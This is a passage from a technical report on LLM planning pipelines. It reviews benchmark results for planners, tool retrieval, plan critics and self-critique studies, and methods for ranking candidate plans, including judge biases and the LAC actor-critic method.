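Models rarely misunderstood the goal, and the most common error for all three models was breaking constraints. Logic errors can be harder to spot. In one task, a shopper wanted to buy toy cars to split equally among three nephews, adding more if the total didn't divide evenly. GPT-5 planned a step to work out how many extra cars were needed, but later steps calculated the price from the original number. Each step looks reasonable on its own, so a reader has to follow the number from one step to the next to see the mistake.

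GPT-5 had the highest share of correct plans, at 74.5%, and the weakest model had 8.4%. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not measure what late-2026 models can do. The table below also gives results for irrelevant tools and for two kinds of impossible task.

| Model | Whole plans correct (%) | Change with irrelevant tools (points) | Refused when information was missing (%) | Refused when a necessary tool was missing (%) |
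|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | −22.0 | 40 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | −7.3 | 43 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | −12.3 | 19 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | −6.6 | 65 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | −13.1 | 56 | 72 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 22.5 | −1.5 | 31 | 29 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 21.8 | −1.0 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | −5.3 | 39 | 30 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 18.1 | +1.1 | 39 | 38 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 16.2 | +1.2 | 6 | 10 |
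| Qwen3VL-30B | 10.7 | −3.3 | 10 | 2 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4 | −3.1 | 35 | 18 |

Long tasks were a problem mainly for weaker models. GPT-4o got 36.1% of plans right when the task took up to five steps and 3.9% when it took more than twenty, while GPT-5 stayed between 73% and 78% at every length. Weaker models also did much better when they had to plan only the next step. On 300 tasks tested both ways, GPT-4o got 73.7% of next steps right and 27.7% of whole plans, while GPT-5 got 87.3% and 80.0%.

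Gemini 3 Pro judged each answer against a reference solution and was told to accept other approaches that would work. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 92.2% of 720 answers, but on only 80.8% when it had no reference. It was usually slightly more lenient than the annotators. Of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers that both checked, it passed 76.7% and the annotators passed 70.0%, though it was slightly stricter than they were on GPT-5's. The gap of about three points between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is therefore too small to show which plans better, but the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is far too large for judging errors to explain. Sun and colleagues also had models revise their drafts, which helped much more with whole plans than with single steps.

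### Irrelevant tools and impossible tasks

For the test with irrelevant tools, Sun and colleagues took 150 whole-plan tasks and added between two and ten tools that sounded relevant but could not help. A task about booking a flight might gain a tool for downloading airline logos. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 77.3% to an average of 55.4%, a drop of 22.0 points, and was 49.7% with ten extra tools. When GPT-5 had to choose just the next step, its accuracy fell by 6.7 points. Sun and colleagues argue that a whole plan offers more chances to pick a wrong tool, and that one bad choice can spoil the steps after it.

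The scoring rule probably accounts for part of the drop. The judge was told to count any use of an added tool as an error, even a harmless one. In one case, GPT-5's plan for a study of an invasive fish queried the correct database, but with the added tools available it also looked up the fish's scientific classification, and the judge failed it for that call. An unnecessary lookup wastes time but doesn't necessarily stop the plan from working. The 22-point drop is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 uses tools it doesn't need, but weaker evidence that its plans would fail.

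The benchmark also includes 400 tasks that no plan can solve. In one, the agent must send a message to an email address that the user mentioned in a phone call that morning. GPT-5 refused or asked for the missing details in only 40% of tasks like this, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 65%. Models did better on tasks with contradictory requirements, refusing 60–80% of them. When Sun and colleagues removed an image that the task depended on, GPT-5 refused 89% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 16%. Many of the other models' plans still included steps to analyse the missing image.

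Some of these tasks are artificial. Those with a missing tool forbid obvious workarounds, such as counting objects by eye, so a model could fail by offering help that a real user might accept. But the missing email address is an ordinary problem, so if the pipeline has an option to refuse, the actor should be able to use it to state what is missing.

### The limit set by the list of options

Irrelevant tools lead to worse plans, so a designer may want to show the actor only the tools it is likely to need. But if the search for those tools misses the right one, the later stages may never receive it. *From Intent to Execution* (Athrey, Pishehvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with this problem. The system divides a request into subtasks. For each subtask, a fast search of a catalogue finds several agents or tools that might handle it, and a language model then ranks them.

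In a test with 199 tools, the fast search put the right tool first 63.1% of the time and in the top five 86.9% of the time. In the other 13.1% of cases, reordering the top five could not help because the right tool was not among them. If a trip needs three tools and each search succeeds independently at the top-five rate, all three will be available only about 66% of the time (0.869³). Reordering the results with GPT-4o raised the first-place rate to 73.3% but lowered the top-five rate to 82.3%.

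Athrey and colleagues then added a critique loop to the full system. The critic checked the plan's logic, its choice of tools and the links between steps, then sent corrections back for another attempt. The score for choosing the right tools (F1, which penalises both missing and unnecessary ones) rose from 0.906 to 0.916 on everyday tasks and from 0.680 to 0.687 on machine-learning tasks. They attribute the small gains to the fixed list of retrieved agents, which the critique can reorder but cannot add to.

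This limit comes from how the stages are connected, and a different design could remove it. Elsewhere, the paper describes a critic that can propose better agents or suggest changes to the plan when none of the options is adequate. A critic that finds no suitable hotel tool could likewise request a new search. The refiner in SGA-ACR is partly free of this limit because it can add subgoals that no candidate contains.

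## The critic: judging whether a plan would work

The critic must predict what would happen if the agent carried out each candidate plan. A fixed checking procedure prevents contradictory verdicts, like the two on the sapling plan in the SGA-ACR logs.

### Checking a plan step by step

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a program that checks three things. Every line of the plan must be a well-formed action, each action's preconditions must hold in the state that the earlier actions produce, and the goal must hold at the end. A language-model critic can follow the same procedure in words:

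1. Check that the step is a permitted action.
2. List its preconditions.
3. Compare them with the current state. If any is false, the plan is invalid.
4. Update the state and move to the next step.
5. After the last step, compare the state with the goal.

In symbols, a state s is a set of facts. An action a has preconditions pre(a), facts it makes true, add(a), and facts it makes false, del(a). The action can go ahead if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the new state is

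s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In Blocksworld, a standard test in automated planning, a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can lift a block or place another on it only if that block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Suppose, for example, that a red block is on a blue one, the blue block and a yellow one are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to put the blue block on the yellow one.

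| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack red from blue | Red is on blue, red is clear, hand is empty | Yes | Hand holds red; blue is clear |
| 2. Stack red on yellow | Hand holds red, yellow is clear | Yes | Red is on yellow; yellow is not clear; hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up blue | Blue is clear, blue is on the table, hand is empty | Yes | Hand holds blue |
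| 4. Stack blue on yellow | Hand holds blue, yellow is clear | No, red is on yellow | |

A critic that doesn't track what step 2 changed can wrongly accept step 4, because yellow was clear at the start. The goal test would not catch the mistake, because a critic that accepts step 4 will also judge that blue is on yellow. The plan becomes valid if step 2 puts red on the table instead.

For the weekend trip, the state would include the time, the traveller's location and the money left. Plan B fails at the hotel because the flight lands after the front desk closes.

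### False acceptance and false rejection

Passing the plan in the table would be a false acceptance. Failing the repaired plan would be a false rejection, which could happen if the critic still believed at step 3 that red was on blue. The two rates have different denominators:

false acceptance rate = invalid plans passed ÷ all invalid plans

false rejection rate = valid plans failed ÷ all valid plans

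A false acceptance can send a bad plan to the agent. A false rejection costs another attempt, and the new plan may be worse.

The share of passed plans that are valid also depends on how good the planner is. Suppose a critic passes 20% of invalid plans and rejects 10% of valid ones. If 40 of 100 plans are valid, it passes 36 valid plans and 12 invalid ones, so 75% of the plans it passes are valid. If only 10 are valid, it passes 9 valid plans and 18 invalid ones, and the share falls to one-third.

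### The early case against self-critique

In self-critique, the model that wrote the plan also checks it. Early optimism about this method came partly from computer science, where checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Three papers from 2023 and 2024 challenged that optimism.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 as both planner and critic on 100 Blocksworld problems. The critic received the rules, the problem and the plan, and could give feedback in any form. The planner then tried again until the critic passed a plan or 15 rounds were up. GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems in one attempt, 55% with self-critique and 88% when a validator (a program that checks plans against explicit rules) replaced the critic. The critic passed 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 (84%)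 of the 45 invalid ones.

That 84% is too high an estimate of how often GPT-4 missed a mistake. The loop ended as soon as the critic passed a plan, and GPT-4 replaced the plans it rejected, so most of the final plans had already passed the critic.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested models on maths, commonsense and factual questions rather than planning. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the model once it was right, GPT-4's maths score rose to 97.5%. They argue that some earlier successes, including Reflexion's, depended on using correct answers in this way.

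They also found a flaw in one of the Self-Refine tests, a writing task in which the feedback prompt gave more information about the requirements than the first prompt did. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the GPT-4 experiment to three more tasks: Mystery Blocksworld, graph colouring and the Game of 24. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names, such as "succumb" for an action and "pain" for a condition. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours. The table gives success rates on 100 problems per task, followed by the critic's error rates on a separate set of proposed solutions.

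| Task | One attempt (%) | Self-critique (%) | Validator names first error (%) | False acceptance (%) | False rejection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 97.1 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 10.4 | 20.7 |

In Mystery Blocksworld and graph colouring, the critic rejected nearly everything, including correct answers, which GPT-4 then replaced with worse ones. GPT-4 judged Mystery Blocksworld plans with 79.6% accuracy, but rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4% because so few of the test plans were valid.

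The false acceptance rate for Blocksworld, 18.6%, is far below the 84% in the earlier paper because it comes from a fixed set of plans. (The paper's own breakdown by type of plan implies 14.2%.) GPT-4 rejected all 100 random plans but passed 17 of the 45 invalid plans it had written itself, which are the kind a critic in a pipeline has to catch.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the argument from computer science does not apply to language models. If a model mostly retrieves something that resembles an answer, they argue, there is no reason to expect checking to be easier for it than solving.

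### A critic that writes out each state

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, reached a more favourable result. They work at Google DeepMind and published the paper in December 2025, but their models date from October 2024. The main one was Gemini 1.5 Pro. The method is a loop:

1. The model receives the rules, usually 16 solved examples and a new problem, and writes a plan.
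2. The same model checks the plan.
3. If it judges the plan correct, the loop ends. Otherwise the plan and the critique go into the next planning prompt, and the model tries again, for up to ten more rounds.

The loop handles one plan at a time, so the critic doesn't rank plans. The critique prompt closely follows the procedure above. For each action, the model must take the preconditions from the rules, verify them, apply the action and write down the resulting state. It may not skip steps, and it must end the critique with one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal was not reached.

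For the main Blocksworld test, the critic also received eight worked examples of plan checks. It checked each plan five times and took the majority verdict. The loop had no validator, though the researchers used one to ensure that the verdicts in the worked examples were right. The tests in the last five rows of the table below gave the critic no worked examples. The right-hand column shows results for the same loop with a validator in place of the critic. The researchers call this the oracle, and it shows what a perfect critic could achieve with the same planner.

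| Task | One attempt (%) | Self-critique (%) | Self-critique, five votes (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | – | 92.7 |
| Logistics (package delivery) | 60.7 | 93.2 | – | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | – | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid (rooms and keys) | 57.7 | 75.2 | – | 79.8 |
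| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | – | 52.3 |

With five votes, self-critique achieved about 95% of the oracle's gain on the smaller Blocksworld problems, about 70% on the harder Logistics problems and about 30% on the harder Mini-Grid problems. The Mini-Grid improvement was within the margin of error. The oracle column also separates the critic's failures from the planner's. On the harder Logistics problems, a perfect critic would have raised the success rate by only 6 points, and the planner would still have failed on 61% of them. On Blocksworld with up to seven blocks, the critic's mistakes lowered the success rate by 13 points, more than the 7 points still lost with the oracle.

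The method also improved two other large models on the smaller Blocksworld problems: Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma-2 27B, a much smaller model, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that self-critique requires a capable model.

The error analysis found that the critic's most common mistake was accepting invalid plans, and that these errors accumulated over the rounds. The critic very rarely rejected valid plans. The loop makes this pattern likely because a single false acceptance ends the search, while a valid plan that the critic rejects can reappear later. If the planner wrote ten invalid plans in a row and the critic had an independent 10% chance of missing each one, there would be a 65% chance that it accepted at least one.

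Voting reduces this risk. Suppose a single check passes 20% of invalid plans and fails 5% of valid ones. With a majority vote of five independent checks, those rates fall to 5.8% and 0.1%. With two checks, where a tie counts as a rejection, they are 4% and 9.8%. In the experiment, two votes worked as well as five, which makes sense if avoiding false acceptances matters most. But votes from one model are not fully independent, and adding more won't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

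### Why the results disagree

The critique prompt explains much of the disagreement. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of it in turn and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems. The planner's first attempt was correct about 56% of the time with every version.

| Critique prompt | Correct at the end of the loop (%) |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, eight worked checks, five votes | 84.6 |
| Full prompt, eight worked checks, two votes | 84.5 |
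| Full prompt, eight worked checks, one check | 79.7 |
| Without the worked checks | 79.5 |
| Also without the rules of the domain | 74.4 |
| Also without the instruction to list preconditions, verify them and update the state | 64.0 |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 57.5 |

The last version still asked the model to reason step by step about whether the plan was correct, but it improved the result by only 1.4 points. It used 3.4 model calls per problem, compared with 6.1 for the full prompt without worked checks, so the critic was approving plans sooner. One of the prompts that Stechly and colleagues print is similar to this version, in that it gives the rules but then just asks GPT-4 to verify whether the plan is valid and, if not, explain why. The worked checks made almost no difference, so they do not explain the disagreement.

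The model had learned the rules to some extent in training, since removing them from the prompt lowered the score by only 5 points. Blocksworld is a famous problem, so a critic checking plans against a company's expenses policy would probably lose more points if the policy were left out of the prompt.

Notation also affected how much self-critique helped. The earlier experiments described the problems in English, whereas Bohnet and colleagues used PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation that lists every precondition and effect. They tested both notations with the older critique templates, one solved example and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In English, self-critique raised the success rate from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% with a request for step-by-step reasoning. In PDDL, it raised the rate from 40.3% to 47.3% without that request and from 39.2% to 65.0% with it.

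The models also differed, but nobody ran the detailed prompt on the original GPT-4, so the size of the model's effect is unknown. Gemma-2's failure suggests that it is considerable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) likewise found that planning success varied more between models than between prompting strategies or agent designs.

The type of task explains some of the negative results in the paper by Huang, Chen and colleagues. A maths word problem does not come with a list of legal moves and their preconditions, so a critic cannot check each step against one. But explicit rules are not enough by themselves. Graph colouring has only one rule, that neighbouring points must have different colours, and GPT-4 still rejected 96% of the correct colourings, often after inventing connections between points.

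Some of the gain in the paper by Bohnet and colleagues may come from letting the model reason in writing rather than from having a separate critic. The planning prompt tells the model to write only the plan, so the critique is its first chance to reason in writing. A newer model that works through the states before it answers might gain less.

Self-critique also used several calls, while the baseline used one. Huang, Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare methods at equal compute. In the GPT-4 tests, sampling 15 plans and choosing the most common raised the Blocksworld score only from 40% to 42%, so extra sampling is unlikely to account for a gain of nearly 40 points.

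### Plan checking in newer models

*ACPBench* (2024) asked models yes-or-no questions about whether a plan was valid. Several small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored between 45% and 64%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Having the model update the state step by step did not help on every task. *ProRAC* (2025) tested this approach on multiple-choice questions about plan validity. GPT-4o's score rose from 40% to 90% on a ferry task and from 40% to 80% on Logistics, but fell from 90% to 30% on a gold-mining task. The average over the six tasks barely changed (57% to 58%). The task scores are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each task had very few questions, so the changes on individual tasks are unreliable.

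Better evidence comes from *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), which used 130 problems in which the model had to find the first impossible step in a plan. This is harder than a yes-or-no question because a guess rarely finds the right step. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, got 93.1% right when it reasoned before answering. Across the models in the study, this kind of checking improved with model size and longer reasoning.

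The same model did worse when it had to search for possibilities. It correctly listed every action available in a given state only 39.2% of the time, and scored 56.9% on questions about which facts could ever become true. When asked to name an action that could never become possible, it scored 6.9%. A critic can therefore be good at finding the broken step in a plan but poor at recognising that no plan could work.

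The results from Huang, Zhang and colleagues show that GPT-4's error rates from 2023 are a poor guide to those of current critics, at least on problems with complete written rules. The team tested no proprietary models, so the results do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

### What makes a critique usable

A critic can correctly reject a plan but give the wrong explanation. Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld plans that each contained a step that could not be carried out. It rejected 70, but named the right step and missing precondition in only 8. A refiner that followed the other explanations would try to fix the wrong problem.

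An accurate explanation can help a lot. In the same paper, GPT-4 solved 60% of Blocksworld problems when a validator told it only that its plan was wrong, and 87% when the validator named the first error. The paper emphasises how little the level of feedback mattered, which is true of its other three tasks but not of Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues found a smaller difference, 74% against 86%, on 50 problems. Listing every error was no better than naming the first in either experiment, perhaps because later errors often follow from earlier ones.

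If the critic's only feedback on the plan in the table above is "the plan is invalid", the refiner has to start again. "Step 4 fails because yellow is not clear" identifies the fault and the missing condition. Adding that step 2 put red on yellow is better still, because step 2 is the one to change. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) produces a correction for the exact step where a model's reasoning first goes wrong.

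A log printed by Bohnet and colleagues shows why the cause of a failure matters. The first plan stacked block 3 on block 2 and later called for picking up block 2. The critic correctly reported that block 2 was not clear, but wrongly reported that it was not on the table. The next plan called for removing block 3 first, which failed because block 5 was on top of it by then. Only the third plan changed the earlier step, putting block 2 in its final place before covering it, but it then added a needless move that made the plan invalid.

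The critic also needs explicit criteria. In Crafter, Fan and colleagues could look up the preconditions of each subgoal in a candidate plan, and they found that the critic did not also need details of neighbouring subgoals. Most everyday requests come without a list of conditions to check, so *PlanGEN* (Parmar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model call to write one. This call extracts the constraints from the request, which for scheduling a meeting include each person's free hours, the length of the meeting and the working day. A second call checks each plan against the list, explains its reasoning and gives a score.

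This system solved 60.7% of calendar-scheduling problems with Gemini 1.5 Pro and five candidate plans, compared with 48.9% for the model alone. The two setups differ in the number of plans, the scoring and the constraint list, so the comparison does not isolate the list's effect. Some failed plans also received high scores.

Extraction can introduce errors too. In one printed example, three people need a one-hour meeting, and one of them, Jerry, is busy from 15:30 to 16:00 and from 16:30 to 17:00. The extracted list has him busy from 15:30 to 17:00, which leaves out his free half hour at 16:00. This did no harm because the half hour was too short for the meeting. If the meeting had been 30 minutes long, a critic using the list would have rejected a 16:00 start, when all three were free.

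A list drawn from the request also omits anything the request doesn't mention. For the weekend trip, the list would include the €600 limit and the museum visit, but not the museum's opening hours, which an earlier step would have to look up and add.

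## Ranking the candidates and choosing one

After the critic has checked the candidates, the system still has to choose one. The critic can accept or reject each plan, score each plan, compare plans in pairs, or rank them all in a single call, as SGA-ACR does.

### Four ways to choose

| Method | Calls for k candidates | k = 3 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject each plan | k | 3 | 20 |
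| Score each plan | k | 3 | 20 |
| Compare every pair once | k(k − 1)/2 | 3 | 190 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | k(k − 1) | 6 | 380 |
| Rank all plans together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A critic that only accepts or rejects may accept several plans or none, so the system needs a rule for both cases. Scores put the plans in order, but they can tie, and a 7 in one call may not mean the same as a 7 in another. Pairwise comparisons can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A single ranking uses the least compute and always gives an order, but its prompt has to hold every plan. Neither comparisons nor rankings show whether the best plan is good enough to use, so SGA-ACR's separate refinement flag is useful.

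A tournament can reduce the number of comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the critic first compares each candidate with two neighbours in a random ring, then compares every candidate with the leaders, called "pivots". With 20 candidates and two pivots, this takes 57 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. With five candidates it takes 12 instead of 10, so the tournament doesn't help a planner that writes only a few plans.

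### An illustration of selection

The rates in this example are invented. Each of three independent candidates has a 40% chance of being valid. The critic accepts 90% of valid plans and 30% of invalid ones. The system then picks at random among the accepted plans, or among all three if the critic rejects them all. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with the false acceptance rate raised from 30% to 60%.

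| Step | 30% false acceptance | 60% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is valid and accepted | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Plan is invalid and accepted | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| Plan is accepted | 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| Accepted plan is valid | 0.36 ÷ 0.54 = 0.667 | 0.36 ÷ 0.72 = 0.5 |
| Rejected plan is valid | 0.04 ÷ 0.46 = 0.087 | 0.04 ÷ 0.28 = 0.143 |
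| All three plans are rejected | 0.46³ = 0.097 | 0.28³ = 0.022 |
| Chosen plan is valid | 0.903 × 0.667 + 0.097 × 0.087 = **0.61** | 0.978 × 0.5 + 0.022 × 0.143 = **0.49** |

Choosing at random, without a critic, would select a valid candidate 40% of the time, and a perfect critic would raise this to the coverage, 78.4%. The critic with 30% false acceptance therefore achieves a little over half of the possible gain, and the one with 60% achieves about a quarter.

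Extra candidates soon stop helping. With ten, coverage rises to 99.4%, but the selected plan is valid only 67% of the time, because the system picks at random from the plans the first critic accepts, and a third of those are invalid. To do better, the critic has to distinguish between the plans it accepts.

### Finer scores

Scores can make that distinction if they don't tie too often. When a model has to give a score from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each number and usually outputs the most probable one. Suppose it gives one plan a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and another plan 60% and 40%. Both plans get a 5, but their expected scores are 4.9 and 4.6. Kwok and colleagues use the expected score:

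R = Σ v · P(v)

where P(v) is the probability of score v. They tested it on completed runs from Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic, ordinary scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons and expected scores never did.

One pair of runs was evaluated 100 times. Ordinary five-point scores favoured the correct run 12 times and tied 88 times. Expected scores favoured it 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale, and favoured the wrong run the rest of the time. If coin tosses had broken the 88 ties, ordinary scores would have picked the correct run about 56 times, so expected scores did better, but by less than the jump from 12 to 77 suggests.

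Across many pairs of one successful and one failed run, the method scored the successful run higher 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% of the time when it averaged 16 evaluations. Splitting the judgement into three criteria (meeting the requirements, producing the right output and avoiding errors) raised accuracy to 78.3%.

This was accurate enough to improve the final choice:

| Benchmark and candidates | Average candidate (%) | Chosen by the critic (%) | Perfect choice (%) |
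|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five runs by GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), one run by each of three models | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

The critic achieved 38% of the possible gain on the first benchmark and 25% on the second. On SWE-Bench Verified, the strongest of the three models scored 76.8% alone. Running all three and choosing among them added only 1.4 points to that. The critic could read what happened when the agent acted, so choosing between plans that nobody has carried out is probably harder.

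### Position, style and the critic's own writing

A critic's choice can also depend on features unrelated to whether a plan would work, such as the plan's position in the prompt. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality.

Judging each pair of plans in both orders makes it possible to distinguish a strong plan from a strong position bias, which look the same when only one order is used. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that appearing first multiplies a response's odds of winning by a fixed factor, and that appearing second divides them by the same factor. Suppose plan A's odds against plan B are 4 to 1 when A comes first and 2 to 3 when it comes second. Without the effect of position, A's odds would be √(4 × 2/3) ≈ 1.6 to 1, a 62% chance of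 winning, and the factor is √(4 ÷ 2/3) ≈ 2.4. The paper reports consistent order effects when GPT-4o-mini compared summaries.

The critic ranked plan A first in both SGA-ACR logs described earlier. Plan A was a defensible choice each time, and two cases prove little, but position bias could also explain the rankings because the critic saw the plans in only one order. With three candidates, rotating the order over three calls would put each plan in each position once.

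Scoring plans separately does not entirely remove the effects of order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that models favour scores in certain positions in the list of options, and that changing the order of the criteria also changes the scores. Averaging over a few random orders of the options reduced the error for most models.

Length and tone also affect which answer a model chooses, especially in pairwise comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a model preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be wordier, more assertive or more flattering. The four judges, open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when they compared the two answers directly, but only 9% of the time when they scored each one separately.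 The figures for wordiness alone were almost the same. Some rewrites may have improved the answer, so a switch was not necessarily a mistake.

They also tested pairs in which both answers followed all the instructions. Separate scores tied in 85–93% of cases, while the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2–7%. The ties between separate scores were correct here, but Kwok and colleagues wanted to eliminate ties between a run that worked and one that failed. A tie harms a planner only when one plan is valid and the other isn't, because the critic's work is then wasted. Pairwise comparison also pushes the critic to choose between equally good plans, and it may then choose based on style.

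Critics also tend to favour text from their own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question in one call, with the authors hidden and the order random. For each answer, the researchers calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

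A positive number means the model placed its own answer closer to first than the other models did. The average was 1.22 positions, and all eight models favoured their own answers. The bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 positions.

This measure compares rankings of the same answer, so it doesn't penalise a model for writing good answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticised earlier tests for failing to separate quality from bias in this way. But the measure does not distinguish a preference for familiar wording from agreement about facts, which the model may get wrong both when it writes the answer and when it ranks it. The bias also ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions in *UDA* (2025), so some models underrated their own answers.

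If the critic's own model wrote all the candidates, this bias should favour them about equally and have little effect on their order, although it could make the critic accept them too readily. The bias matters more when a designer uses several models to get varied plans. Using a critic whose model wrote none of the candidates avoids the most direct form of the bias. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families.

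### LAC: combining the critic's score with the actor's preference

The methods above use only the critic's judgement, but the actor's probabilities also contain information about which candidate is likely to work. LAC (LLM-based Actor-Critic), introduced by Dong, Duan and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making of Large Language Models via Actor-Critic*, combines the two. It chooses one action at a time rather than a whole plan:

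1. The actor proposes several actions, each with a probability π(a).
2. A model predicts what would happen over the next few steps after each action.
3. Given that prediction, the critic assigns probabilities to the words "GOOD" and "BAD" as its verdict.
4. The system converts these probabilities into a value, Q, and uses it to adjust the actor's preferences.

The value is the logarithm of the odds of success:

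Q(a) = log [P(GOOD) ÷ P(BAD)]

Q is zero when the two words are equally likely and positive when "GOOD" is more likely. The new preferences, π_new, are the solution to an optimisation problem. The system looks for the distribution π′ that maximises

E[Q(a)] − (1/α) · KL(π′ ‖ π)

The first term is the average value of actions drawn from π′. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far π′ has moved from the actor's original preferences. Rearranged, the whole expression equals a constant minus (1/α) · KL(π′ ‖ π_new), where

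π_new(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(αQ(a))

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is π′ = π_new. The system then takes the action with the highest new probability, without changing any model's weights. At α = 0 it follows the actor alone, and it relies more on the critic as α grows.

Suppose the actor gives a museum visit on Monday a probability of 0.6 and one on Sunday 0.3. The critic gives "GOOD" a probability of 0.4 for Monday and 0.7 for Sunday, and the rest to "BAD". At α = 1, the system multiplies each of the actor's probabilities by the critic's odds of "GOOD". Monday scores 0.6 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 0.40 and Sunday scores 0.3 × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.70, so Sunday ranks first. At α = 0.5, the system uses the square root of the odds, and Monday ranks first by 0.49 to 0.46.

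The choice of α affected some models much more than others. In one navigation task, Gemma-7B succeeded 54% of the time at α = 0.5 and 76% at α = 2, while CodeLlama-7B stayed between 40% and 46% at every setting.

On the ALFWorld household tasks, LAC beat ReAct with all four small models. The table gives success rates with and without fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of recorded runs.

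| Model | ReAct (%) | LAC (%) | ReAct, fine-tuned (%) | LAC, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20 | 39 | 38 | 79 |
| Gemma-7B | 54 | 59 | 70 | 84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31 | 71 | 73 | 78 |
| Mistral-7B | 34 | 57 | 65 | 79 |

Some of these gains come from another part of LAC. A model writes a short note on whether each previous action helped, and the actor reads these notes. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an actor with the notes but no critic succeeded on 21%, 46%, 39% and 31% of tasks with the four models, in the order of the table. With the critic added, the rates were 32%, 46%, 39% and 32%. The critic therefore clearly raised the success rate only for CodeLlama-7B, although the average reward, which gives partial credit, rose at least slightly for every model.

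Dong and colleagues also compared word probabilities with asking the critic to state a probability of success. The stated number was often an uninformative 0.5. Using word probabilities raised the average WebShop reward by 0.02–0.03 for three models and made almost no difference for Mistral-7B. The paper reports larger differences in success rate, but its success rates for the stated-probability version are identical to those for a different variant across all four models, which may be a copying error. The rewards are therefore safer evidence.

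Two problems make it hard to use LAC to choose whole plans. LAC needs word probabilities, which some proprietary models do not provide. The probability of a text also shrinks with each added word, so multiplying by it would favour short plans unless the designer corrected for length.

### How accurate the critic has to be

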